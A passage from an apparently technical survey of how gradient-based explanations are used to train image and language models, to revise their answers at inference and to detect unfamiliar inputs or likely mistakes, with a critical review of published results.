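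Ross and colleagues also describe a procedure that needs no masks. It trains a network, marks the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trains another network that is penalized for relying on them, and repeats. Each network therefore has to learn a different rule, and an expert picks the one that makes sense. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition recovered normal accuracy, though by the last repetition some of the networks had started using the squares again.

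### When a gradient at one point is not enough

In a linear model, the marked weight determines the gradient everywhere, but a deep network's gradient can vary between inputs. The squares in Decoy MNIST have only ten shades in training, one per digit. A network could keep its gradient near zero at each of those shades and change its output steeply between them. It would then pass the test on every training picture while still using the shade to predict the digit.

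Ghitu and colleagues address this by penalising the largest gradient in a region around each training example:

$$\lambda \max_{\lVert \xi \rVert < \epsilon} \left\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \right\rVert_2$$

Here $m$ is the mask of irrelevant features and $\xi$ is a change of limited size to those features. If $\epsilon$ is large enough to reach from one shade to the next, training penalizes the steep steps. Finding the exact maximum is intractable for deep networks, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it by random sampling, by following the gradient uphill, or by computing an upper bound. They report accuracy six points higher on average than earlier methods of this kind, and say that masks on 20% of the training examples are enough.

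Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, make a broader objection. Penalising a wrong reason does not ensure that the network learns the right one, and the gradients of the label loss and the penalty can pull the weights in opposite directions. In their method, people mark a small region that is sufficient for the label, such as a bird's beak, and training alternates between two stages:

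1. The whole network trains on the label loss for a batch of pictures.
2. The system blanks out everything except the marked region and passes both the masked and the full picture through the convolutional layers. It then adjusts an extra linear layer, which sits after the convolutional layers, so that the features of the full picture come to resemble those of the masked one.

With $f$ for the convolutional layers, $m$ for the extra layer and $x'$ for the masked picture, the second stage minimises

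$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\mathrm{softmax}(f(x'))\,\big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(m(f(x)))\bigr)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Only the weights of $m$ change in this stage, so the two losses never compete over the convolutional layers. No gradient-based explanation is involved; the mask itself is the explanation.

Tao and Shokri tested small networks on two-class problems: drawings of foxes versus cats, triangles pointing up or down, and two bird species that differ mainly in beak size. The accuracies below are averages over repeated runs.

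| Task and number of training pictures | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Tao and Shokri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox or cat, 100 | 62.1% | 60.1% | 79.9% |
| Fox or cat, 1,000 | 83.7% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| Triangles, 100 | 68.7% | 64.3% | 87.4% |
| Birds, 60 | 68.4% | 74.9% | 86.0% |
| Birds, 60, with misleading coloured squares | 69.8% | 73.3% | 87.8% |

The gradient penalty helps on the birds and hurts on the drawings, a much weaker result than Ross and colleagues got. But on their Decoy MNIST task a person can point to the one misleading feature, whereas on the bird task nearly everything except the beak is unhelpful.

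The comparison may also overstate the new method's advantage. Tao and Shokri tried several learning rates for it and chose 0.001 for the label loss, while the networks trained on labels alone used 0.01. On 100 fox and cat pictures, the label-only networks vary by 12 points between runs, compared with two for the new ones. If 0.01 is too high, some label-only runs would fail, which would lower their average and widen their spread.

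A different test gives some reason to think their networks learned the intended rule. After training on 100 foxes and cats, the networks had to classify the heads alone, a triangle for a fox and a circle for a cat. They scored 81.3%, compared with 62.3% for networks trained on labels only. But the ablations, which remove parts of the method one at a time, never replace the masks with random ones. Random masks are an important control because *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) found that random cues also improved accuracy.

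### Masks from other models

People no longer have to draw every mask. In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) use a language model to list the visible parts that identify each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird. A second model finds and outlines those parts in each picture. The researchers then fine-tune vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and exchange information between them, so that the network's relevance map fits the outlines. They compute this map by passing shares of the output score back through the network instead of using plain gradients. The new information comes from what the two helper models learned in their own training.

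The fine-tuning uses only 1,500 pictures, three for each of 500 classes. Elisha and colleagues report better accuracy on five collections that differ from the training data, including sketches and objects seen from unusual angles, and the benefit extends to classes left out of the fine-tuning. The networks are much larger, and the pictures harder to classify, than in most work on explanation-guided training.

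They also found that fitting the map to the outlines required an added loss that ties the network to its own predictions. Without this loss, the maps came to look very much like the true outlines of the objects, but accuracy fell severely.

### Computing and annotation costs

Reflective-Net's second stage adds computation for every picture it labels. A network trained with self-explanation or a gradient penalty takes the same amount of computation to run as before. Tao and Shokri's method leaves one extra linear layer. For a classifier that will label millions of pictures, even a training method that needs a lot of computation can soon use less in total than a second stage.

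The methods differ widely in how much computation training takes. In Gu and colleagues' method, the heatmaps add almost none if they come from a ResNet's final feature maps. Only an average and one linear layer follow these maps, so each gradient is a last-layer weight divided by the number of positions. A gradient penalty takes more computation because training has to differentiate a gradient, which means backpropagating through the backward pass as well. Searching for the largest gradient in a region multiplies this computation by the number of points tried. Learning by Self-Explaining is the slowest in the published timings. Stammer and colleagues measured 0.71 seconds per batch for one round of explaining, reflecting and revising, more than 200 times the 0.003 seconds for ordinary training. They note that their code is less optimised than the standard training code, but that training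 the critic inside the learner's own training would remain a bottleneck.

Human corrections also cost money. Tao and Shokri cite prices of 1.2 cents for a label and 3.6 cents for a box around a region, so a picture with both costs 4.8 cents. Explanations therefore save money only if they cut the number of pictures needed to less than a quarter. On the fox and cat task, 50 pictures with explanations cost $2.40 and gave about the same accuracy as 500 with labels alone, which cost $6.00. The advantage disappears at higher accuracy, where 500 pictures with explanations cost $24 and gave 87.4%, while 1,500 with labels alone cost $18 and gave 88.1%.

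## Feeding explanations back at inference without retraining the model

Explanation-guided training changes a network's parameters, but several other systems leave the trained model unchanged and use explanations at inference. They may feed back an enlarged region of a picture, a list of words, or weights on parts of the input. Some also train a second model to help, but either the model that gives the first answer or the one that gives the final answer stays unchanged.

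### Cropping the picture and looking again

Cao, Liu and colleagues built an early system of this kind, which they called a feedback network, in *Look and Think Twice* (2015). They take a pretrained classifier such as GoogLeNet and put a gate after every ReLU. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies an activation, and all gates start at 1. To search a picture $I$ for class $k$, the system adjusts the gates $z$, but not the weights, to maximise

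$$s_k(I, z) - \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

where $s_k$ is the class score and $\lambda$ is a charge for each open gate. Each round changes a gate by $\alpha\,(\partial s_k/\partial z_i - \lambda)$, with $\alpha = 0.1$. If $\lambda$ were 0.2, a gate whose gradient stayed at −0.3 would fall by 0.05 per round and close after 20 rounds, while a gate with a gradient of 0.5 would stay open. After 10 to 50 rounds, the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels gives a map of where the object is, and the system draws a box around it.

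The classifier then uses the boxes to look again:

1. It shrinks the picture to 224 by 224 pixels and predicts the five most likely classes.
2. It runs the feedback search for each of these classes, which gives five boxes.
3. It cuts the boxes out of the original picture, which has about 375 by 500 pixels, resizes each one to 224 by 224, and classifies it.
4. It ranks the resulting 25 labels, five per crop, by confidence.

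On about 50,000 ImageNet pictures, feeding explanations back at inference lowered GoogLeNet's error from 32.28% to 30.49%, or about 900 fewer mistakes. When the object filled less than a fifth of the picture, accuracy rose by almost five percentage points. In one example, the first answer was "Italian greyhound" and the second, correct one was "Ibizan hound".

The larger gain on small objects suggests that the improvement comes from the extra detail in the crop. An object that fills a fifth of the picture has about 37,500 pixels in the original but only 10,000 in the version that the network receives first. The second stages of Reflective-Net and Introspective Learning, by contrast, get nothing that the first stage's input lacked. Cao and colleagues similarly attribute the improvement to efficient use of computation, not to simulating human vision.

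The paper compares predictions from five crops with a single prediction from the whole image. Combining predictions from several crops is a standard way to raise accuracy, and the paper doesn't test crops placed without feedback. Feedback did locate objects better than plain gradients, with an error of 38.8% against 44.6%, but both methods were given the correct label in that test.

### Checking the evidence for each candidate

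In *Guided Zoom*, Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2018) check whether a classifier's first answer had good reasons behind it, which a second look at a crop doesn't do. They compare the evidence for each likely class with the evidence behind correct answers in training. They work with classes that look alike, such as dog breeds. On a collection of 120 breeds, their ResNet-101 ranks the correct breed first for 86.9% of test pictures and among its top five for 98.9%, so perfectly reordering those five would raise accuracy by 12 percentage points.

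To prepare the system, the researchers take training pictures that the first network classifies correctly and locate the evidence for the correct class. They use contrastive Excitation Backprop, whose result isn't strictly a gradient. In a backward pass, it sends a signal from a class through positive weights and removes evidence that also supports other classes. The researchers cut out a 150-by-150-pixel patch around the strongest point, cover that point with a black square, and look for the next-best evidence. They then train a second ResNet-101, the Evidence CNN, to recognise the class from these patches.

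One of their test pictures shows a yellow-breasted chat, which the first network classifies as a yellow-throated vireo. The system locates evidence for "vireo", cuts out the patch, and reads off the probability that the Evidence CNN gives to "vireo". It repeats this for two more vireo patches, covering the previous evidence each time, and then does the same for "chat" and the other leading classes. The final score of class $c$ is

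$$S_c = 0.4\,p_c + 0.3\,q_{c,0} + 0.2\,q_{c,1} + 0.1\,q_{c,2}$$

where $p_c$ is the first network's probability and the $q$ values are the Evidence CNN's probabilities for the three patches.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first network gives 0.50 to "vireo" and 0.40 to "chat". The vireo patches score 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 for "vireo", and the chat patches score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 for "chat". The totals are 0.37 for "vireo" and 0.57 for "chat", so the answer changes to "chat", which is correct. If the first network had given "vireo" 0.99 and "chat" 0.01, "vireo" would have stayed ahead by 0.57 to 0.41 with the same patch scores.

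Bargal and colleagues report these accuracies when the system reconsiders the top five classes:

| Collection | First network | Alone | With Guided Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 200 species | ResNet-101 | 82.3% | 85.4% |
| Birds, 200 species | MA-CNN | 86.5% | 87.7% |
| Dogs, 120 breeds | ResNet-101 | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Aircraft, 100 variants | ResNet-101 | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Aircraft, 100 variants | MA-CNN | 89.9% | 90.7% |

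The gain holds on all three collections and for MA-CNN, a stronger network that already attends to several parts of a picture. On the dogs, the gain is 1.6 of the 12 points available. In the later journal version, Murino (2021) tests several ways to locate evidence, alone and in combination, and reports an improvement on a fourth collection.

The Evidence CNN is a full-sized second network trained on close-ups, so some of the system's gain may come from combining two classifiers. Training the Evidence CNN on randomly placed patches could serve as a control, but the 2018 paper compares Guided Zoom only with the first network alone and with other published methods.

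The training patches all support the correct class, but most patches at inference support wrong ones. A patch picked because it resembles a vireo may get a high vireo probability whatever bird it shows. But this effect raises the scores of all candidate classes, so comparing them can still be informative.

### Zooming in with vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in text. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei et al., 2025) found that such models often focus on the right part of the picture and still answer wrongly. The study measured attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each part of its input. For questions about writing in pictures, attention to the region containing the answer was about equally strong whether the model answered correctly or not.

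The ViCrop method uses the model's attention or gradients to choose a region of the image, enlarges it, and gives it to the same model along with the whole image. One gradient-based version comes from *Towards Perceiving Small Visual Details in Zero-shot Visual Question Answering* (2023), which crops the region where the model's decision is most sensitive to the pixels. Using the model's own gradients avoids bringing in outside knowledge from a separate object detector.

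Zhang and colleagues also measured how much an ideal crop helps. They cropped each picture to the known location of the answer, which is equivalent to using an oracle explanation. The table covers questions whose answer fills less than 0.5% of the picture.

| Model | Whole picture only | With ideal crop | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1% | 55.8% | 43.6 |
| InstructBLIP | 21.8% | 69.6% | 47.8 |
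| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4% | 70.0% | 30.6 |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4% | 70.4% | 13.9 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 75.6% | 9.9 |

Better models have less to gain, probably because they already perceive more detail. ViCrop's own tests used InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, two of the models with the most room for improvement, so its gains there don't reliably predict how much it would help a model that handles small details well.

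### Putting keywords in the prompt

With language models, the explanation can go back in as words. AMPLIFY, which Krishna, Ma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models*, adds keywords to the worked examples in a prompt:

1. Choose a small proxy model, such as GPT-2 or BERT, whose gradients are cheap and accessible.
2. Collect labelled questions that the large model gets wrong, and keep those on which the proxy is most confidently wrong.
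3. Explain the correct answer to each question by computing gradients in the proxy, and pick the five words with the highest scores.
4. Put each question in the prompt with a sentence naming these words as important clues, followed by the correct answer.

The default score multiplies each word's gradient by its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in the network. The other three methods tested also use gradients. The gradients come from a different model than the one that answers, and they cover only the worked examples. For a new question, the large model imitates those examples by writing its own keywords before its answer. AMPLIFY is a second look only in a loose sense, because it never explains or revises a first answer to the new question.

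In one case, a short circuit happens when a black wire and a red wire touch a battery at the same time, although the red wire is never supposed to touch it. With ordinary prompts, GPT-3.5 answered incorrectly when asked whether the red wire caused the short circuit. With AMPLIFY, it picked out phrases such as "never supposed" and answered correctly.

Over seven tasks, GPT-3's average accuracy was 56.8% with prompts whose examples contain only answers, 58.0% with reasoning written by people, and 67.2% with AMPLIFY. For GPT-3.5, the averages were 60.8%, 62.9% and 72.7%. On arithmetic word problems, AMPLIFY scored 27.4%, above the 22.7% for answers only but well below the 43.5% for human reasoning. Krishna and colleagues expected this because a list of keywords cannot describe several steps of calculation.

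Some of the tests are very small. The scores on Snarks, a sarcasm-recognition task, are consistent with a test set of 36 questions, which would mean that GPT-3.5's rise from 75.0% to 91.6% came from six more correct answers.

Much of the gain also seems to come from the choice of examples. When the examples were chosen at random but still had keywords, the averages fell to 59.3% and 62.0%, only 2.5 and 1.2 points above answers alone. Oddly, the examples the proxy got wrong with the least confidence worked nearly as well as those it got wrong with the most. Krishna and colleagues didn't test the selected examples without keywords or with random keywords.

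The proxy models were poor at these tasks. GPT-2 scored 7.4% on a commonsense test where guessing gives 20%, and 29.1% after training on the task. Krishna and colleagues think GPT-2 still understands language well enough to pick useful words. But keywords from a model that can't answer the questions probably don't explain how to answer them.

### Using the same model to explain and answer

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024), in *Self-AMPLIFY*, remove the proxy. One model with at most seven billion weights selects the examples, supplies the explanations and answers the new questions. As in AMPLIFY, the explanations concern the correct answers to the worked examples. They come from four methods, only one of which is based on gradients:

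- **DeepLift** sends contributions backwards through the network, relative to a baseline in which padding replaces the question. Bhan and colleagues class it as a gradient-based method.
- **KernelSHAP** changes parts of the question repeatedly and estimates from the model's outputs how much each word matters.
- **Self_topk** asks the model to name the most important words.
- **Ph-CoT** asks the model for a three-step explanation in sentences.

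They gave every method the same worked examples, which makes the comparison fairer than in the original AMPLIFY tests. The figures below are averages over five tasks and two ways of choosing examples. In Auto-CoT, the model reasons step by step about each example without being told the correct answer.

| Model | Answers only | Auto-CoT | AMPLIFY | DeepLift | Ph-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 53.5% | 60.7% | 58.0% | 61.1% | 65.4% |
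| Zephyr-7B | 50.8% | 56.4% | 58.0% | 57.6% | 59.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 52.9% | 53.8% | 53.8% | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 40.6% | 39.2% | 40.2% | 39.1% | 41.6% |

Explanations written as sentences, which use no gradients, did best with all four models. Gemma-2B gained almost nothing from any method, perhaps because it is too small to reason from the examples. Each result comes from a single run, and two of the five tasks have fewer than 40 test questions.

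A noise control with Mistral-7B, averaged over ten runs, gives better evidence about the keywords. Accuracy was 57.7% with DeepLift, 57.5% with KernelSHAP, 57.6% with words the model named itself, and 54.6% with random words. Relevant keywords therefore raised accuracy by about three points over random ones, but computing gradients was no better than asking the model for a list. Bhan and colleagues don't assess the quality of the explanations and warn that poor ones can also raise accuracy.

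### Rebalancing the picture and the text

Vision-language models sometimes mention objects that aren't in the picture. A model that has already written "fork" and "spoon" may add "beer" because these words often occur together. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to correct such errors word by word, without retraining.

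At each step, their system computes how strongly the next word's scores depend on each part of the picture, the prompt and the text so far. It links each noun already written to the part of the picture that influenced it most. Before the next noun, it runs the model again with only those linked parts and the text, which gives a second set of logits, $z^o$. With $z$ for the original logits, the corrected ones are

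$$\hat z = (1+\alpha)\,z - \alpha\,z^o$$

Suppose $z$ is 3.0 for "beer" and 2.5 for "plate", and $z^o$ is 3.2 for "beer" and 1.5 for "plate". With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected logits are 2.8 and 3.5, so "plate" now scores higher. The correction favors "plate" because that word depended on the rest of the picture, while the fork, the spoon and the earlier words were enough to suggest "beer". The system chooses $\alpha$ from the gradients so that the rest of the picture has as much influence as the text, up to a fixed limit.

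Wang and colleagues tested this on models including LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and InternVL2. They report best-case gains of 8% on each of two hallucination benchmarks. The threshold at which the method cuts off a long answer ranges from 2.5% to 25% depending on the model, although they describe the method as free of model-specific adjustments.

### Do the gains hold for current models?

Nobody seems to have repeated AMPLIFY or ViCrop on models from 2026, so the published gains may not carry over. Zooming may help these models less, since ideal crops had a smaller benefit for GPT-4o. Keyword prompts may also help less with models that already write out their reasoning, since AMPLIFY fell far behind human reasoning on arithmetic.

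Several groups now use attributions to train vision-language models instead of feeding them back at inference. *Saliency-R1* (2026) objects that most methods for locating evidence in these models need gradients or repeated forward passes. During training, it rewards the model when the model's evidence map matches regions that people marked. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen3-VL-4B with 1.5 times the normal weight on the 40% of tokens in a response that have the highest attribution scores.

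*Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) rewards Qwen3-VL-8B for attending to the objects that its reasoning mentions. The trained model has the highest average over 25 benchmarks and the best score on nine of them, while the original model is best on seven. These results concern recent models, but they support using explanations as a training signal, not feeding them back at inference.

### When the first answer and its explanation are both wrong

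A loop can recover from a wrong first answer only if the correct answer is still available and the explanation leads to something useful.

| System | What it feeds back | What could be new | Possible final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Five enlarged regions | Detail lost when the picture was shrunk | Any class |
| Bargal and colleagues | Patches for the leading classes | What a second network learned from close-ups | The top three or five classes |
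| Zhang and colleagues | One enlarged region and the whole picture | Finer detail | Any text |
| Krishna and colleagues | Keywords for worked examples | The choice of examples and a proxy's hints | Any text |
| Bhan and colleagues | Keywords or sentences for worked examples | Hints from the same model | Any text |
| Wang and colleagues | Weights on parts of the picture | Nothing beyond the original input | Any text |

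An explanation of the wrong class can still produce a useful crop. A box drawn for "Italian greyhound" will usually contain the dog, and the classifier can then recognise it as an Ibizan hound. If the box covers a different object, the feedback network may choose a confident label for that object, because it ranks only the labels from the crops. ViCrop keeps the whole image in the input, so a bad crop may distract the model but doesn't remove the evidence it needs.

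Guided Zoom can't classify a picture correctly if the correct class is missing from its shortlist, which happens for 1.1% of the dog pictures when the shortlist has five breeds. A more common problem may be that a wrong class on the shortlist also has convincing patches, in which case the Evidence CNN can reinforce the mistake.

AMPLIFY and Self-AMPLIFY explain known correct answers, so a wrong answer to a new question can't corrupt the explanations in the prompt. But the model also writes keywords or reasoning for the new question, and neither system checks them. If the model picks misleading words, it may base its answer on them.

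Wang and colleagues' method is vulnerable to the model's earlier mistakes. If the model has written "fork" and the picture has no fork, the method still links the word to the part of the picture that influenced it most, which may show a knife. The correction then reduces the knife's influence on the model's next noun, making the model less likely to name an object that is really there.

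## Deciding when the first answer should be doubted

In default-interventionist theory, a trigger determines when slow thinking starts. Reflective-Net and Introspective Learning have no such trigger, so they use extra computation on every image, and their second stage can change correct first answers to wrong ones.

Deciding when to doubt a first answer requires a number that separates doubtful answers from sound ones. The first stage's own confidence can be misleading, because networks are often confident about images unlike any they trained on. Researchers have therefore looked for other signals, and several have proposed the size of a gradient. Most of this work concerns such unfamiliar images, known as out-of-distribution inputs.

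### Two opposite predictions

In 2020, Jinsol Lee and Ghassan AlRegib proposed that unfamiliar inputs should produce larger gradients with respect to the weights. They reasoned that a trained network already has the features it needs for familiar pictures, so a large change to its weights would suggest an unfamiliar one.

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, predicted the reverse, that unfamiliar pictures would produce smaller gradients than familiar ones. Their method, GradNorm, measures how strongly the weights would have to change for the network to give every class the same probability. A network is usually confident about a familiar picture, so its probabilities are far from even and the gradient is large. They expected its probabilities for an unfamiliar picture to be more even.

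Igoe, Chung and colleagues point out in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (2022) that both methods use the same loss despite their opposite reasoning. This loss is the cross-entropy between the network's probabilities and a uniform distribution. The last-layer formula shows which prediction to expect from it.

### What GradNorm measures

For a target $q$, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the last layer's weights is $(p - q)h^{\mathsf T}$, where $p$ is the list of probabilities and $h$ the list of penultimate activations. GradNorm sets every entry of $q$ to $1/N$, for $N$ classes, and adds up the absolute values of all the entries in the gradient:

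$$S = \sum_j\sum_k \left|p_j - \tfrac{1}{N}\right||h_k| = \Bigl(\sum_k |h_k|\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_j \left|p_j - \tfrac{1}{N}\right|\Bigr)$$

The GradNorm score is the size of $h$ multiplied by the distance of $p$ from uniform. For example, two pictures might both have $h = (1, 2)$, whose size is 3. If the first has $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, the differences from one third are about 0.367, 0.133 and 0.233, which add up to 0.733, so its score is 2.2. If the second has $p = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$, the differences add up to 0.133 and its score is 0.4, so GradNorm would treat it as the less familiar picture.

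Apart from a factor of $N$, this gradient is the same matrix that Introspective Learning produces with cross-entropy. GradNorm reduces the matrix to a single number instead of passing it to a second network.

The result reverses if the target is the predicted class $c$. The same sum is then $2(1 - p_c)$ times the size of $h$. The two pictures score 1.8 and 3.6, so the less certain one has the larger gradient, as Lee and AlRegib expected. Huang and colleagues saw this reversal in a network trained on ImageNet. With the predicted class as the target, familiar pictures tended to have smaller gradients than unfamiliar ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily. Switching to the uniform target cut the false positive rate on one collection of scene photographs by about 48 percentage points.

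They tested GradNorm on four collections of photographs whose subjects are not among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Its average false positive rate at 95% true positives was 54.7%, compared with 77.0% for plain confidence and 71.0% for the energy score (the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits). This was a large improvement in 2021, but more than half of the unfamiliar photographs were still accepted as familiar.

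GradNorm also worked best with gradients from the last layer alone. Using all the network's weights raised the false positive rate to 69.4%. The best version therefore depends only on $h$ and $p$, which are available after an ordinary forward pass.

### Removing the gradient

Igoe and colleagues tested whether the gradient contributes anything. They took networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) or CIFAR-10, and used each of the other two datasets as unfamiliar data, which gives six pairs. They compared seven gradient scores with simpler scores that use only the network's output, then repeated the main comparisons on the ImageNet test that Huang and colleagues used. The figures are average AUROCs.

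| Score | Six small pairs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 0.932 | 0.792 |
| Distance of $p$ from uniform | 0.935 | 0.816 |
| Energy alone | 0.910 | 0.827 |
| GradNorm, last layer | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| ExGrad, last layer | 0.925 | 0.694 |
| Size of $h$ × energy | 0.896 | 0.879 |

GradNorm's output term alone beats the full GradNorm score on five of the six small pairs. The gap is largest when a network trained on digits has to reject CIFAR-10 pictures (0.974 against 0.896). The exception is a network trained on CIFAR-10 that has to reject house numbers, where GradNorm scores 0.995 and the output term 0.948. Plain confidence also beats GradNorm on average.

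On ImageNet, the size of $h$ matters. Multiplying it by the distance from uniform, which gives GradNorm, raises the AUROC from 0.816 to 0.864. But multiplying it by the energy score works even better on all four collections, and that product isn't the size of any gradient the researchers computed. Measuring the size of $h$ differently raised the average to 0.917, though Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair because they chose the measure using the test pictures.

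ExGrad, the paper's own gradient score, averages the size of the gradient over the labels, weighted by the probabilities the network gives them. It was the best gradient score on the small pairs and by far the worst score in the table on ImageNet. This may be because two factors in its formula work against each other. In the last layer, ExGrad equals twice the size of $h$ multiplied by $\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$, and familiar pictures tend to have a large $h$ but a small sum.

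Igoe and colleagues also tested Lee and AlRegib's idea that large gradients indicate missing features. They designed a loss that combines the new picture with one training picture from each class, so that the network can't fit the new picture while ignoring the others. If missing features were the cause, gradients from the whole network should detect unfamiliar pictures better than gradients from the last layer. Instead, the whole network averaged 0.787 and the last layer 0.925. Nearly all of this difference comes from the CIFAR-10 network, where the whole-network score was no better than chance. On the other four pairs, the two scores were within 0.03 of each other. The experiment doesn't support the idea, but a technical failure on one network could explain the result.

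### What deeper gradients might add

The best defense of gradients is that this criticism is conclusive only for the last layer. A gradient with respect to the weights of earlier layers also depends on those layers' activations and weights, so $h$ and $p$ don't determine it. Igoe and colleagues accept that gradients may contain useful information, and argue only that the information existing methods use is easy to get in other ways.

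Their appendix gives the reply some support. On three of the six pairs, a score that uses gradients from the whole network has the highest AUROC. With house numbers as the familiar collection and digits as the unfamiliar one, for example, such a score reaches 0.862, compared with 0.811 for the distance from uniform. But the best formula differs between pairs, so nobody could have known in advance which one to use, and picking the best of a dozen scores after seeing the results exaggerates their value. On ImageNet, the whole-network version of GradNorm also did much worse than the last-layer version.

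One can also defend GradNorm as a source of ideas. Researchers found the product of the two terms by working out a gradient, and the product has no settings to tune. This is a good reason to study gradients, but a system can use the product as a trigger without computing one.

### Introspective Learning and unfamiliar pictures

The second stage of Introspective Learning also produces probabilities, so existing detectors can use them in place of the first stage's. Prabhushankar and AlRegib tried this in 2022 with two detectors. One measures confidence directly. The other, ODIN, first rescales the logits and slightly adjusts the image using the gradient with respect to the input. CIFAR-10 was the familiar dataset, and the table gives false positive rates at a 95% true positive rate.

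| Unfamiliar pictures | Confidence, first stage | Confidence, second stage | ODIN, first stage | ODIN, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 58.7% | 19.7% | 52.3% | 9.3% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 61.4% | 51.3% | 66.8% | 48.5% |
| Places365 | 58.0% | 54.4% | 42.2% | 51.9% |
| LSUN-C | 28.0% | 27.5% | 6.6% | 23.7% |

The second stage helps greatly on textures and clearly on house numbers. On the two collections of scene photographs, it has little effect with plain confidence and makes ODIN worse. It more than triples the share of unfamiliar pictures that ODIN fails to flag on LSUN-C. Prabhushankar and AlRegib note that textures and house numbers differ more from CIFAR-10 than natural scenes do. A user who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar pictures to expect can't tell which stage to rely on.

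The ODIN columns differ in logit scaling as well as features. The researchers divided the first stage's logits by 1,000, as ODIN normally requires, but did not rescale the second stage's. Some of the difference in results could come from this scaling.

Another test altered the pictures slightly to fool the detector. With plain confidence, the first stage's AUROC was 0.30 on textures and 0.25 on Places365, well below the 0.5 of random scoring, while the second stage scored 0.96 and 0.79. These are the largest differences in the paper's detection results. The paper does not say whether the attack was designed to fool the second stage as well. If it targeted only the first, an attacker who knew about both stages might be much more successful.

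### Gradient Short-Circuit

A more recent method changes the activations instead of measuring a gradient's size. Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, suppose that an unfamiliar picture gets a high score by accident, through a few large activations, while a familiar picture's score rests on many. Their method works as follows:

1. The network predicts a class, and a backward pass computes the gradient of that class's logit with respect to the penultimate activations.
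2. The system sets the 5% of activations with the largest gradients to zero.
3. It estimates the new logits from the gradients, which avoids a second forward pass, and flags the picture if the new energy score is low.

Suppose the gradients for three activations are 3, 0.5 and 1, and the system removes only the first activation. A picture with activations (2, 1, 0.5) has a logit of 7, which falls to 1. A picture with activations (0.5, 4, 3.5) also has a logit of 7, but it falls only to 5.5. The energy score can then separate the two pictures, even though their original logits were equal.

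Gu, Qiao and Li say that gradients around unfamiliar pictures point in erratic directions. This can't be the explanation in the penultimate layer, because a logit is a weighted sum of the activations and its gradient is the list of weights for that class, so every picture with the same predicted class has the same gradient. The method could store a fixed list of activations to remove for each class and skip the backward pass.

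The reported results are strong. On CIFAR-10, the average false positive rate over six unfamiliar datasets is 7.9%, compared with 13.9% for the best competing method and 48.7% for plain confidence. But some published figures are inconsistent. On ImageNet, six of the competing methods each have identical results for two different networks, including the spread between runs, which can't be right. The CIFAR-100 error for the default setting is 23.2% in one place and 25.8% in another. The comparison needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

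Work on detectors of this kind continues. *Medix* (2025) uses gradient statistics and unlabelled data, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) cites GradNorm.

### Wrong answers on familiar pictures

A classifier also makes mistakes on ordinary pictures, and these are the mistakes a second stage might correct. *Counterfactual Gradients-based Quantification of Prediction Trust in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024) introduced the GradTrust score for this purpose. The method labels all ten of the most likely classes other than the prediction as correct and computes the last-layer gradient of a squared error. It then measures the variance of the gradient's entries for each class and divides the largest variance by the average of the others.

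The last-layer formula also simplifies this score. Each class's gradient is $h$ times that class's output error, so its variance is the variance of $h$ times the square of the error. On the most direct reading of the definition, the variance of $h$ cancels when one variance is divided by the others, and the score depends only on the logits. With logits of 10, 6 and 5 and two alternative classes, the errors are 10, 5 and 4, and the score is 100 divided by the average of 25 and 16, or about 4.9. If the second logit is 9 instead of 6, the score falls to 2.5. GradTrust therefore compares the winning class with its alternatives, much like the margin, which is the gap between the two leading classes.

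Prabhushankar and AlRegib tested the score on 50,000 ImageNet pictures with 14 pretrained networks. They plotted accuracy against the score's percentile and measured the area under the curve, which is larger when the score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

| Score | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) |
|---|---|---|
| GradTrust | 91.8 | 87.8 |
| Margin | 83.9 | 88.7 |
| Confidence | 79.0 | 86.0 |
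| GradNorm | 71.9 | 78.5 |

GradTrust is well ahead on the older networks, but the plain margin beats it on five of the seven most accurate ones. GradNorm is good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but it is worse than plain confidence at detecting mistakes on all 14 networks.

The negative log-likelihood of the predicted class falls whenever that class's probability rises, so this baseline should rank pictures in the same order as confidence. Yet for ResNet-18 it scores 85.4, more than six points above confidence. At least one of the two must be computed from some other quantity, which makes it harder to judge how good the simple scores are.

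This test also counts some reasonable answers as mistakes. In one picture that both confidence and GradTrust rated highly, the network was right and the official label was wrong. Other pictures contained two objects from ImageNet's list, such as a baseball and a chain-link fence.

A classifier's first pass scores every class, so a small margin between the top two scores is a conflict between two fast answers. The system can detect this conflict before any slow work begins. De Neys's objection to theories of how people switch from fast to slow thinking, that a wrong intuition has nothing to conflict with, therefore doesn't apply to a classifier.

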